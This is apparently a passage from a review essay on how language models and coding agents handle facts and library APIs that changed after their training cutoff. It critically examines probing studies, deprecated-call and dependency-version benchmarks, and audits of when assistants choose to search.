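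The near-chance AUROCs come from a different comparison, in which the detectors had to separate changed facts from unchanged ones. These models had learned very little about the people in the questions. Correct answers about unchanged facts made up only 7% to 22% of all answers, and wrong answers about unchanged facts, most of which the researchers class as fabrications, made up 50% to 84%. Most answers in both groups were therefore guesses. Entropy is high for a guess in either group, and Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge that fabrications about unchanged facts dilute at least one of the signals. A model that answered most of the questions about unchanged facts correctly might produce a higher AUROC.

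The 55% figure also covers only answers like Tuchel, which were outdated before training ended. The paper gives no separate entropy for answers like Galtier, which were true at the cutoff and are the kind that later changes make outdated. These could well be harder to catch, because the training data contained two of Tuchel's successors as alternative answers but would contain none for someone still in office at the cutoff.

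Even on the more generous reading, entropy is a weak filter. On average, it misses more than half of these stale answers, and it flags some correct ones. It is better at catching fabrications, which had the highest entropy.

### What the trained probe reads

The probe's high scores need an explanation because the probe, like the model's confidence, depends on weights that contain no information about what changed after training. It must be detecting something else that tends to accompany change, and there are three plausible candidates.

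A probe for outdated facts could be relying on expected turnover, which is how often a given kind of fact changes. Football coaches, for example, change more often than company owners. *MuLan* (2024) found that models are less confident about changeable facts than about permanent ones, and that a probe can easily distinguish the two from a model's internal state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the questions concern coaches, of whom 90% have changed since the cutoff, and half concern owners, of whom 10% have changed. A detector that recognised only the kind of post would have an AUROC of 0.90, close to the average of 0.89 for the real probe for outdated facts.

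The real mix of posts is less extreme, so turnover probably doesn't explain everything. But Elbadry and colleagues report no baseline that predicts change from only the kind of post and the year, so it is hard to know how much the probe adds.

The researchers favour another explanation, that names compete when several people have held a post, because the model may activate several names while retrieving one. To test this, they calculated a direction in the activations that separates stale answers from correct ones, and pushed the models' activations along it. The stale name became less likely in all five models they tried, and the current holder's name became more likely or stayed about the same. In most models, similar shifts between holders occurred when the original answer was correct or fabricated, so the researchers concluded that the direction reflects competition among names rather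 than staleness. Removing the direction hardly changed the answers, and with Llama 2 it changed none of 300.

This is reasonable evidence about that direction, but the researchers calculated it separately from the probe's, by a different method and from one kind of post, heads of government. Competition is also hard to separate from turnover, because a post that often changes hands has more former holders to compete.

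The remaining possibility is that the probe reads the year in the question. Every question names one, and a later year leaves more time for the fact to have changed. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) showed that linear probes can recover dates from a model's activations, so the probe could be using this information. Elbadry and colleagues called this problem the calendar-token confound. When they included questions about years before the cutoff, all six AUROCs rose to at least 0.94, and they accept that part of the increase came from reading the year.

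To fix this, they kept only questions about years after the model's cutoff. Since every remaining question is past the cutoff, detecting that no longer helps a probe, but detecting how far past the cutoff the year is still can. For Llama 2, the remaining questions cover several years, up to 2026, and a team is much more likely to have changed coaches by 2026 than by 2023. For the three models with a June 2024 cutoff, the questions cover two years at most. The probe's AUROC was highest for Llama 2 and lowest for those three. This is consistent with the probe relying on the year, although the later models also provided fewer examples of changed facts to train it on.

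Elbadry and colleagues offer a further experiment as proof that the probe reads each model's knowledge. They picked facts that had changed between two models' cutoffs, asked both models the same questions, and ran each model's activations through its own probe. Across twelve pairs of models, the earlier model got the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time. The later model got a high score and the earlier model a low one in at most 0.2% of cases. The researchers argue that the questions can't explain the difference because they were identical for both models.

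The experiment rules out a detector that responds to a question in the same way whatever the model, but the probes could still be relying on the question's year. Each probe learned from labels that depend on its own model's cutoff, so each could have learned its own threshold. Given the same question about early 2023, a probe for Llama 2 (cutoff September 2022) that had learned only "later than September 2022" would give a high score, while a probe for Mistral 7B (cutoff September 2023) that had learned only "later than September 2023" would give a low one.

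The rarity of the reverse pattern also doesn't show that the probes read more than the year. Any year past the later model's cutoff is also past the earlier model's, so two probes that read only the year would almost never produce that pattern. Both published results are what we would expect from such probes.

Questions about years after both cutoffs would be more informative. If someone became a coach in the spring of 2023 and still held the job in 2025, a probe that detects only the year should give both models a high score for a question about 2025. A low score for Mistral would be evidence that the probe detects more than the year. The experiment may well include such questions, but the paper doesn't report them separately. Removing the year from the questions would also be a good test.

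Hossain and colleagues ran something close to that second test. They also trained a linear probe, to detect when a model prefers an old holder even though it can produce the new one. On their plain questions, which contain no year, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, and they call automatic detection an unsolved problem. The comparison gives some reason to think that the year in the question contributes a good deal to the higher scores. It isn't decisive, because the two probes had different targets and Hossain and colleagues used models without instruction training.

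Elbadry and colleagues also ran five tests of whether the probe merely repeats information about confidence or correctness, and their evidence here is stronger. When they removed the confidence and correctness directions from the activations and trained a new probe, its AUROC changed by no more than 0.001. The probe does pick up something that the confidence measures miss, but that could be the kind of post or the distance from the cutoff, so the tests don't show that it detects actual changes.

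### From a probe to a decision to search

A probe that detects only turnover and elapsed time could still be useful to an agent. It would flag the coach but not the owner, which is roughly how a sensible person decides what to check. In its review of earlier work, the paper claims that searches triggered by the probe give comparable accuracy with less retrieval. However, the section it cites as evidence contains no retrieval experiment in the paper's first version, and the appendix describes selective retrieval as future work. For now, there are no figures showing that the probe makes an agent more accurate or reduces the number of searches it runs.

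Most developers couldn't use the probe because it needs labelled examples for each model and access to the model's activations, which providers of hosted models generally don't expose. If it is only detecting turnover and elapsed time, a developer could get much the same information from the current date and a list of how quickly different types of fact change.

The study's models are also small and old, with 2 to 9 billion parameters and no training data later than June 2024. Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for the largest models, and newer work on confidence hasn't answered that question. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) includes Claude Sonnet 5 but excludes claims whose truth changes over time. The two-governors example applies to a model of any size, but the share of stale answers that a filter lets through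 may not be 55% in a current model.

Asking the model how sure it is seems no more promising. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions give less accurate confidence ratings than the base models they came from. The paper also argues that models are overconfident in answers that they generated themselves. That would be a particular problem in an agent, because its prompt fills up with its own earlier statements.

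Models are sometimes good at detecting when they lack information. Pęzik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after its last measured cutoff, and one version of GPT-4o declined 99%, but the small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13%. Many of those questions gave a date or described an event that wasn't in the model's training data. A question about who runs the data-protection authority does neither, and the model can answer it with a name from its training data.

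This affects how developers should write an agent's instructions. Telling an agent to "search if you are unsure" may well catch an invented citation or a half-remembered parameter. But the agent could still address a letter to last year's commissioner without searching, because the model's confidence in that name was high when its training ended and nothing has lowered it since.

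## Code written from memory for libraries that have changed

Researchers can measure outdated knowledge more precisely in software than almost anywhere else. Most programs rely on libraries, packages of code that other people maintain, and use each one through its API, the named functions and parameters it offers. Each release has a number, a date, and notes listing what changed. Old releases usually stay available, so a researcher can install a version from 2021 beside one from 2023 and run the same line of code on both.

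In Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, the violin plot used to have a parameter called `bw` for the bandwidth, for example, which controls how smooth the shape looks. Version 0.13.0 replaced it with two parameters, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

```python
# Before seaborn 0.13.0
sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw=1.5)

# From seaborn 0.13.0
sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)
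```

In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for a plot in seaborn 0.13.0 with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5. The model used the older `bw` parameter, which seaborn had deprecated but not removed. The answer failed only because the researchers' test rejected that parameter. In an ordinary project, the code would probably have drawn a chart and printed a warning.

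### Old calls in half-finished code

In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of how often models write deprecated calls. They collected 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement from the documentation of eight popular Python libraries. In public code, they found 9,022 functions that made the old call and 19,103 that made the new one. They cut off each of these functions just before the call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, write the next line.

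Most of the answers used neither function. Among the 9% to 23% that used one of them, 25% to 37% used the deprecated one, with GPT-3.5 having the highest rate. This rate depended heavily on the surrounding code. It was 70% to 90% when that code came from a function that had originally used the deprecated call, and 9% to 18% when it came from a function that had used the new call. The examples included about twice as many functions with the new call, which lowered the overall rate. With equal numbers of each, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 50%.

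An agent that extends a five-year-old program is likely to continue in that program's style. This is sometimes the right choice, because a project that still runs on an old release of a library may need the old function. Wang and colleagues didn't check which release each project used, so some of the deprecated calls they counted may have been correct for their projects.

The rate was below 20% for NumPy and scikit-learn but 50% to 70% for PyTorch, a machine learning library. PyTorch deprecated `torch.gels()` in August 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq()`, then deprecated `torch.lstsq()` in June 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq()`. A model trained on code from all three periods has learned three names for much the same job. The researchers found that old calls were generally more common where the code around the old and new functions looked alike, presumably because that code then gave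 the model few clues about which period it came from.

### Code that has to run on a stated version

GitChameleon 2.0 tests whether model-written code works. Misra and colleagues wrote 328 problems by hand, each about a documented change in one of 26 Python libraries. They name the library version in the prompt, install exactly that version, and use hidden tests to check the answer. Most of the largest commercial models solved 48% to 51% of the problems from memory, and Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 55.2%. Problems about features newly introduced in a release were the hardest, with success rates of 25% to 50%.

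The researchers also tried two kinds of help. In one, a retrieval system added the three most relevant pages of documentation to the prompt. In the other, the model received the result of a simple test and could revise its code.

| Model | From memory | With documentation | After a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

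Documentation might have helped more if the system had retrieved more than about half of the relevant pages. The test results may have given too much help. The message rejecting GPT-4o mini's chart included an instruction to use `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead, which is almost the whole fix. If the visible tests have messages like that, the last column overstates how much test results would help in an ordinary project, where few people write tests that fail when code uses a deprecated parameter.

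Agents with a search tool did no better than plain models unless they could also run code. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems from memory but only 24% to 34% as an agent that could search the web, depending on the search service. With a sandbox, an isolated environment for running its code, the agent solved 33% to 50%. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and searching with DuckDuckGo went from 41.7% to 55.3%. Misra and colleagues describe the improvement as general, though one of the nine combinations of model and search service got slightly worse.

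GitChameleon 2.0 uses library versions from 2014 to 2023, chosen because they were in most of the models' training data. A model that fails has usually confused several versions from its training data, and some failures must come from writing newer code for an older library. The failure rate of about half therefore doesn't measure how often models give outdated answers or how they handle library changes after their cutoff.

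### Twenty-nine versions of three libraries

In *LibEvoBench*, a much larger test from June 2026, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues worked out which public functions existed in each of 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, and with which parameters. They call a function stable if it stayed identical in all the versions they tracked, and evolving if it appeared, disappeared or changed its parameters. Depending on the library, between 33% and 71% of functions were evolving.

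Thirteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba answered about 124,000 questions. Each question required the model to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, or list a function's parameters for a given version. The researchers used four levels of prompt for the missing calls.

| Level | What the prompt contains | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The surrounding code | Starting point |
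| L1 | The code and a description of the function without its name | 10 to 20 points better than L0 |
| L2 | The same, with the library's version number | About the same as L1 |
| L3 | The function's name and the version | A different task: the model supplies the parameters |

Scores on stable functions were nearly the same for every release, but scores on evolving functions fell as the releases got newer. On PyTorch, GPT-5.1 scored 7.5 points lower on evolving functions than on stable ones for the oldest release and 24.8 points lower for the newest. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap was smaller, growing from 5.6 to 11.5 points. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, larger models scored higher throughout but declined in almost the same way as smaller ones. Cipollone and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated part of the study with Django, Transformers and aiohttp.

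Even with step-by-step reasoning on, GPT-5.1's gap grew from 5.2 to 21.7 points. In the Vietnamese address tests, by contrast, reasoning with a date in the question nearly eliminated the outdated answers. A model can learn a reform of 34 provinces as a single fact, but it has to learn thousands of library functions one at a time.

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models benefit from documentation but not from a version number. Models did improve at L1, where they were given a description of what the function does, with its name and any mention of versions removed. But this description mainly tells the model which operation the programmer wanted, so the improvement doesn't show that documentation corrects outdated knowledge. The lack of improvement at L2 is also hard to interpret. A version number could most directly prevent models from naming a function that exists only in other versions,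 but they very rarely made that mistake. Most of their wrong answers were either real functions that didn't fit the task or invented ones.

The questions about parameters are better evidence that models confuse versions, because each question stated the version and the models still listed some parameters from a different one. The table gives the results for evolving PyTorch functions.

| Model and task | Correct | Real, but the wrong function | From another version | In no version |
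|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, naming a function | 54.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.5, naming a function | 84.3% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, naming a function | 79.8% | 9.9% | 0.5% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.1, listing parameters | 61.5% | – | 12.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.5, listing parameters | 87.1% | – | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, listing parameters | 85.3% | – | 6.8% | 7.9% |

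The researchers call errors in the "from another version" column anachronistic. They say most errors come from confusing real functions rather than inventing them, and their NumPy results support this. But on PyTorch, GPT-5.1 made up function names more than three times as often as it picked a wrong real one, and even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the two kinds of error almost equally often. Some of the parameters in the last column may be valid, because a function can accept parameters that its published signature doesn't list.

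To rank the models, Cipollone and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the stable score *S* and the evolving score *E*, 2*SE*/(*S* + *E*), which limits how much a good stable score can make up for a poor evolving one. Scores of 90 and 60, for example, give 72 rather than the ordinary average of 75. They then subtract half of the standard deviation of *E* across versions and half of the rate of anachronistic errors. GPT-5.4 came first with 86.0, followed by GPT-5.5 with 85.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 81.0, while the smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 52.6.

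### Why newer releases score lower

The training cutoff explains part of the decline. Among models whose cutoff fell within the range of releases, scores on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. But GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than every release in the test, and their scores on evolving functions still fell further behind with each newer release.

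Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to how much code people had written for each version by the time of training. They also argue that if nearness to the cutoff were responsible, scores on stable functions would have fallen too. That doesn't follow, because a stable function has the same correct answer in every release, so a model trained on nothing from the newest release would still get it right.

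The three models with late cutoffs are stronger evidence, but nearness to the cutoff is hard to separate from the amount of code, because few people have had time to write about a release from shortly before the cutoff. Some of the evolving functions in the newest releases are also new and may always remain obscure. To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to count how often each function occurs in a model's training data, which the developers of the commercial models don't publish. Still, the explanation agrees with the Cochrane reviews and the Paris Saint-Germain coaches, where older text also seemed to outweigh newer text. A later cutoff will probably help a coding agent less than the date suggests, particularly with a library that changed a few months before the cutoff.

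### Old calls that still run

Cipollone and colleagues gave the models no tools in their main tests. They defend this choice by arguing that an agent may write hundreds of library calls in a file in one go, and looks something up only when it recognises that it doesn't know it. If the agent is unaware that a function has changed, it writes the version it remembers. Libraries often keep old functions for years, so the code runs and passes automatic checks, and nothing prompts the agent to search.

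The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool and reasoning time for 16,444 PyTorch questions, each of which stated the version. The model never used the tool. However, their usual instructions still told it to output only the missing code, which could plausibly have discouraged searching, so the result is weaker evidence about agents than it looks.

The main reply is that an agent can find out what is installed. It can read the library's source code or built-in help, run its own program and respond to error messages. In GitChameleon 2.0, agents did better when they had a sandbox, which supports this. But an agent that has no doubts about a function has no particular reason to open its documentation, and error messages help only when something fails. Seaborn's old `bw` parameter, for example, produces only a warning, which an agent can easily ignore. Developers can configure Python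 to treat deprecation warnings as errors, which would bring some of these calls to the agent's attention.

LibEvoBench doesn't show how common silent failures are, because the researchers never ran the models' code. Their category of real but wrong functions includes both old functions that would still do the job and unrelated ones that would crash or give wrong results. They leave tests of complete agents to future work. In many silent failures, the program does what its user wanted at first, then breaks a year or two later when an upgrade removes the old function.

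### Versions with known vulnerabilities

An outdated library version can expose a program to known security vulnerabilities. Version 41.0.3 of the Python library `cryptography` installs without error but has seven publicly recorded vulnerabilities. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it as an example of a version that a model might recommend. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked for a version number beside each library. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks involved at least one version with a known vulnerability.

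Information about most of the vulnerabilities could have been in the models' training data. Between 72% and 91% of the vulnerabilities were public before the model's cutoff, and the versions that models chose were typically 9 to 31 months older than the cutoff. Both ranges are approximate because the researchers got the cutoff for six of the ten models by asking the model itself, which is unreliable. Different models also tended to choose the same versions. For instance, NumPy 1.24.3 made up 43% of all the NumPy versions they gave. This again looks like the effect of accumulated code.

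The headline figures overstate the role of memory. The researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and they assumed the newest release when a model gave no version. When they asked for a separate list of requirements, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only about 6% of its library uses, yet 28% of the tasks counted as vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable versions in that test must therefore have been newest releases. When they instead asked for a version beside each library, the model gave one 95% of the time, and the share of vulnerable tasks rose to 46%. The 18-point difference is a better, though rough, estimate of how much GPT-5.4's remembered versions added to that share.

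Those models answered single questions, and agents in real projects seem to do better. In 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% added a new library. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that agents introduced a known vulnerability in 2.46% of their changes to dependencies, the outside libraries that a project uses, and did so more often than human developers. The agents' pull requests fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924. When they introduced a vulnerability, both agents and humans could have chosen a safe version more than 80% of the time. Both studies use pull requests from before the current models, and their figures don't separate outdated memory from other reasons for choosing an old version.

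To study where agents get their version numbers, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, wrote 60 tasks that each call for a popular package without naming it, and ran each task three times with two coding agents. They excluded runs where the agent didn't add the package, and counted a version as stale if it wasn't the latest release.

| Package system | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
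|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated jobs) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The agents did well where a standard command, such as `npm install` or `cargo add`, finds the latest release and records it. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents typed versions from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. With Maven, Opus checked the public package registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14, which probably explains most of the difference between them.

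This partly answers the argument about silent failures. The agents that used `npm install` didn't need to suspect their knowledge was old, because the usual way of adding a package includes a lookup. Writing an ordinary function call into a file involves no such lookup.

The agents chose some of the outdated versions deliberately. Both sensibly chose an old release of Kotlin for a project that had to run on Java 7. DeepSeek saw that the latest release of a database connector was 26.7.0 but still chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". In two other runs it looked up the latest version, but the search index it used was out of date.

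Sharma and colleagues built a tool, also called YUL, that makes the lookup compulsory. It checks every version against the package registry before the agent can save the file, blocks old ones and gives the release to use. With YUL installed, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 stale runs and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. DeepSeek sometimes treated the correction as a possible attack, and in one run it maintained that version 7 didn't exist. Other experiments directly study this conflict between memory and supplied text.

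A compulsory check seems more reliable than an instruction. When Wang, Wu and colleagues told models to choose safe versions, the results hardly improved, but supplying versions from an outside source substantially reduced vulnerabilities. However, YUL checks only whether a release is the latest, and the GPT-5.4 results show that the latest release can have known vulnerabilities. An agent that installs packages would need to check a vulnerability database as well as the registry.

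## Audits of whether assistants search when they need to

A compulsory check like YUL's removes the agent's choice about whether to look something up, but it covers only version numbers. For other facts, such as the commissioner's name or the price of a text message, the agent usually decides whether to search. The Tow Center blamed this decision, called search triggering, for ChatGPT's denial that Maduro had been captured. Two audits have measured search triggering in commercial products, using fixed lists of questions.

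### Searching too little and too much

An assistant can answer from memory when it should search, or search when its memory is good enough. The harm from a missed search depends on what the agent does with the outdated answer. A wrong name on a letter is embarrassing, but a wrong retention period for records could put a physiotherapy practice in breach of the law.

A needless search wastes time and money. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 searches, according to Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*. That doesn't include the tokens the model uses to read the results. The results can also make an answer worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that search generally improves accuracy on questions that have an answer, but makes models less likely to decline questions that have none. Needless searching is more common in reasoning models and "deep research"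 systems, and it builds up over the turns of a conversation, so it could be a larger problem for agents that run for hundreds of turns. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, add that every search exposes an agent to malicious pages and may leak private information.

Researchers disagree about when a search is needed. Some say it is needed when the fact is newer than the model's training cutoff, and others when the model's own answer would be wrong. A model that would give the wrong name for who ran a small charity in 2016 needs a search by the second definition but not by the first. The choice of definition greatly affects the audits' figures.

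### Questions about who holds a post now

Kale took questions about the past and rewrote some in the present tense. For example, "Who was the CEO of Company X in 2021?" became "Who is the current CEO of Company X?" Kale kept 288 whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs, so that a model answering from memory would be wrong. A second set has 783 questions about dated facts from before the cutoffs, which a model could in principle answer without searching. In August 2026, four models answered both sets. They had access to their providers' search tools and could search at most twice per question, but the prompt did not tell them to search.

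| Model | Searched, current facts | Searched, older facts | Older facts right without search | Older facts right with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 78% | 52.3% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 87% | 41.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 84% | 75.5% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 77% | 73.1% | 86.8% |

The models each failed to search for between 18 and 36 of the 288 current facts, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong. Overall accuracy was 61% to 71%. Missed searches caused only about a fifth to two fifths of each model's errors, and most errors came when the model searched and still got the answer wrong.

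Kale also tried a system that runs a Google search for every question, summarises the top two results and gives the summary to the same model. This raised accuracy to between 85% and 91%, a gain of 19 to 25 percentage points. Missed searches can explain at most 6 to 13 points of that gain, so the rest must come from better queries or better results. The result still suggests that a developer loses little by making search compulsory for questions known to concern the present.

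The models searched for 77% to 87% of facts that had been settled for years, nearly as often as for current ones. Much of the high search rate for current facts in the first column may therefore come from a general tendency to search rather than from detecting that an answer might have changed.

Most of these searches were needed, though. GPT-5 mini searched for 607 of the 783 older facts, and without search it would have got only 40% of those right. When it answered from memory instead, it got 94% right. The corresponding figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 are 36% and 79%. Both models were evidently more likely to search when their answer from memory would have been wrong. For the two larger models, Kale's figures are inconsistent. The breakdown for GPT-5 implies that it could have answered at most 47% of the older questions from memory, but the paper gives its accuracy without search as 75.5%.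 The two models' search rates for older facts come from the same breakdown, so those rates are less certain.

Searching also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Of the questions it searched for, GPT-5 mini had answered 244 correctly from memory, but it got 26 of those wrong once it had the search tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33 of 243 in the same way. Searching corrected far more answers, 246 for GPT-5 mini and 295 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so Kale reasonably concludes that it is generally safe for questions like these.

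Kale also asked the models how confident they were. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 8 to 14 percentage points without the search tool and 17 to 27 points with it. Kale attributes the gap with search to overconfidence, but that can't fully explain GPT-5's 17-point gap if its accuracy was measured on the same questions. GPT-5 got 90.7% right with search, so overconfidence could account for at most 9.3 of those points. Stated confidence seems to be a worse guide to accuracy once a model can search, and Kale advises developers not to rely on it alone.

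### News questions and general knowledge

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested five products on 400 multiple-choice questions. Half cover details from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, dates the researchers believe fall after all five models' cutoffs. The other half cover general knowledge, and every model got at least 98.5% of these right without searching. Each question has a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer".

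Each product received two scores, both averages of the points in the table and both running from −1 to 1. The Net Awareness Score covers the news questions and rewards searching, while the Knowledge Integrity Score covers general knowledge and rewards answering directly. One news question asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in Delhi on 18 November 2025 (gold). One general knowledge question asks which agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms (the Arms Trade Treaty).

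| What the model does | Points, gold question | Points, arms question |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and answers correctly | +1 | −1 |
| Searches, then answers wrongly or chooses "not enough information" | 0 | −1 |
| Answers correctly from memory, for the right reason | 0 | +1 |
| Answers correctly from memory, for another reason | −1 | 0 |
| Answers wrongly from memory | −1 | 0 |
| Chooses "not enough information" without searching | −1 | −1 |

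Another language model judged whether the stated reason was right, to catch lucky guesses. On the gold question, for example, anyone who knows roughly what gold costs could pick it out from the price in the question.

| Product | Searched, news questions | Searched, general knowledge | Net Awareness | Knowledge Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
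| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | −0.15 | 0.42 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast came close to searching only when they needed to. Mistral Small rarely searched, although it was right 38 of the 39 times it did. On 90 of the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information". Pathirage and Srijomkwan suggest that it detected that it lacked the answer but didn't search, though they accept that it may just choose that option often.

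Mistral's low score depends heavily on how the researchers score these refusals. If a refusal without a search scored 0 instead of −1, Mistral's Net Awareness Score would rise from −0.51 to about −0.04. This distinction matters for agents, because one that stops and reports that it lacks information does less harm than one that carries on with a wrong answer. The Knowledge Integrity Score also calls for caution, because the top three products in the table lost nearly all of their points to the judge's verdicts on reasons, and the researchers hadn't checked that judge against human ratings. Without those verdicts, the three products would score 0.97 to 0.99.

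Both audits tested GPT-5 mini on questions that supposedly needed no search. It searched for 78% of them in Kale's audit and 1% in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's. This is probably because Kale's older facts are mostly obscure, such as who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, while Pathirage and Srijomkwan chose facts that nearly every model has learned. GPT-5 mini seems to search when it hasn't learned an answer, which doesn't protect an agent when a fact it learned well has since changed.

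### What the researchers warn about

Pathirage and Srijomkwan call their study preliminary and are open about its faults. The fifth product, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is missing from the table because their code recorded a search whenever Gemini returned any response. The faulty data would give Gemini a Knowledge Integrity Score of −1, and they warn readers not to conclude that it searches for everything.

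The researchers don't trust the figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku either. It apparently ran searches for 124 news questions, then chose "not enough information" on 79 of them. In 31 of those 79 cases, it described the date as "future" or "fictional" when giving its reason, so the search results may never have reached the step that produced the final answer. A 100-token output limit could have cut them off. The search indicators for the other three products look plausible from the code, but the researchers couldn't check them because they hadn't stored the raw responses.

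The products also received different prompts. The researchers meant to tell all of them to search only for "current, real-time information" or obscure facts they didn't know. GPT-5 mini never received this instruction, and Grok's prompt contained a stray sentence about extracting invoice data. GPT-5 mini's advantage over Mistral could therefore be partly because its prompt didn't discourage searching. However, Grok received the instruction and still searched almost as often as GPT-5 mini.

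Some of the questions are faulty too. A few refer to "the article" without naming it, and one is based on a television premiere on "Sunday, November 18, 2025", which was a Tuesday. Models without a search tool still got 69% to 79% of the news questions right, so they could often work out or guess the answer. Each model also answered each question only once per condition. These problems make small differences between products meaningless, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between search rates of 90% and 20%.

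### When the question contains no word about time

Of the 200 news questions, 117 contain a year or a word such as "recent", "latest" or "today", compared with only one of the general knowledge questions. A simple program that searched whenever a question contained one of these cues would have searched for 58% of the news questions and almost none of the others, easily outperforming Mistral Small. To test how much the products relied on these cues, Pathirage and Srijomkwan divided the news questions into those with a cue and those without.

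| Product | Searched, with a time word | Searched, no time word | Net Awareness, with | Net Awareness, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | −0.28 | −0.81 |

When prompts had no time word, GPT-5 mini missed 18% of the searches it needed instead of 2%, and Grok missed 23% instead of 1%. Mistral almost completely stopped searching. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no such drop in searching, but its search indicator is unreliable.

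The instruction to search for "current, real-time information" may have caused some of this, since it is almost an instruction to look for time words. It can't be the only cause, because GPT-5 mini wasn't given it. The two groups of questions may also differ in other ways, and the researchers divided them after seeing the results, using a rough list of words. A cleaner test would be to ask the same question with and without "latest". Still, Claude's answers in Caswell's small test for Tom's Guide showed much the same pattern.

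The wording effect is a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot about the news often says "today" or "this week". An agent breaks one request into steps such as "install the payment library", "set the retention period" and "address the letter to the commissioner". None of these steps contains a time word, even if the original request asked for everything to be up to date. All three depend on facts that can change, and the model probably already has an answer for each.

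Neither audit directly tests questions where the model has an old answer and the wording doesn't signal that it may be outdated. Kale's 288 questions concern facts that have changed, but they include signals such as "current" or "as of now". The news questions without a time word mostly concern events the model has never heard of, so it has no old answer to fall back on. An agent at work often has an old answer and no signal, and its search rate could well be lower than the 77% to 82% for Grok and GPT-5 mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never searched in the PyTorch test by Cipollone and colleagues, though that test may have discouraged searching.

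Developers could try to restore the signal that prompts a search by having the agent write "install the current release of the payment library" in its plan. The audits suggest that this would make the agent search more often, but neither tested it. Developers could also give the agent a list of the kinds of fact it must always look up. This wouldn't depend on wording, but someone would have to decide which facts are worth checking.

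### Training a model to decide

Developers can also train models to decide better when to search, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and receives a reward for each success. Search-R1, a method from 2025, rewards only correct final answers. Since a search rarely hurts the score and often helps, the model learns to search for almost everything. Lin and colleagues found that trying to correct this by slightly reducing the reward for each search makes models skip searches they need.

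Their own method, AdaSearch, separates deciding whether to search from answering the question. A model first practises answering questions both from memory and with search. It then answers each training question several times from memory. If it is right at least half the time, the correct decision for that question is "answer from memory", and otherwise it is "search". The researchers then train the model to reason about each question and make that decision before doing anything else.

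They tested this on two small models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with about 3 billion parameters each. The last two columns of the table show how often the model's memory was right on questions it didn't search for.

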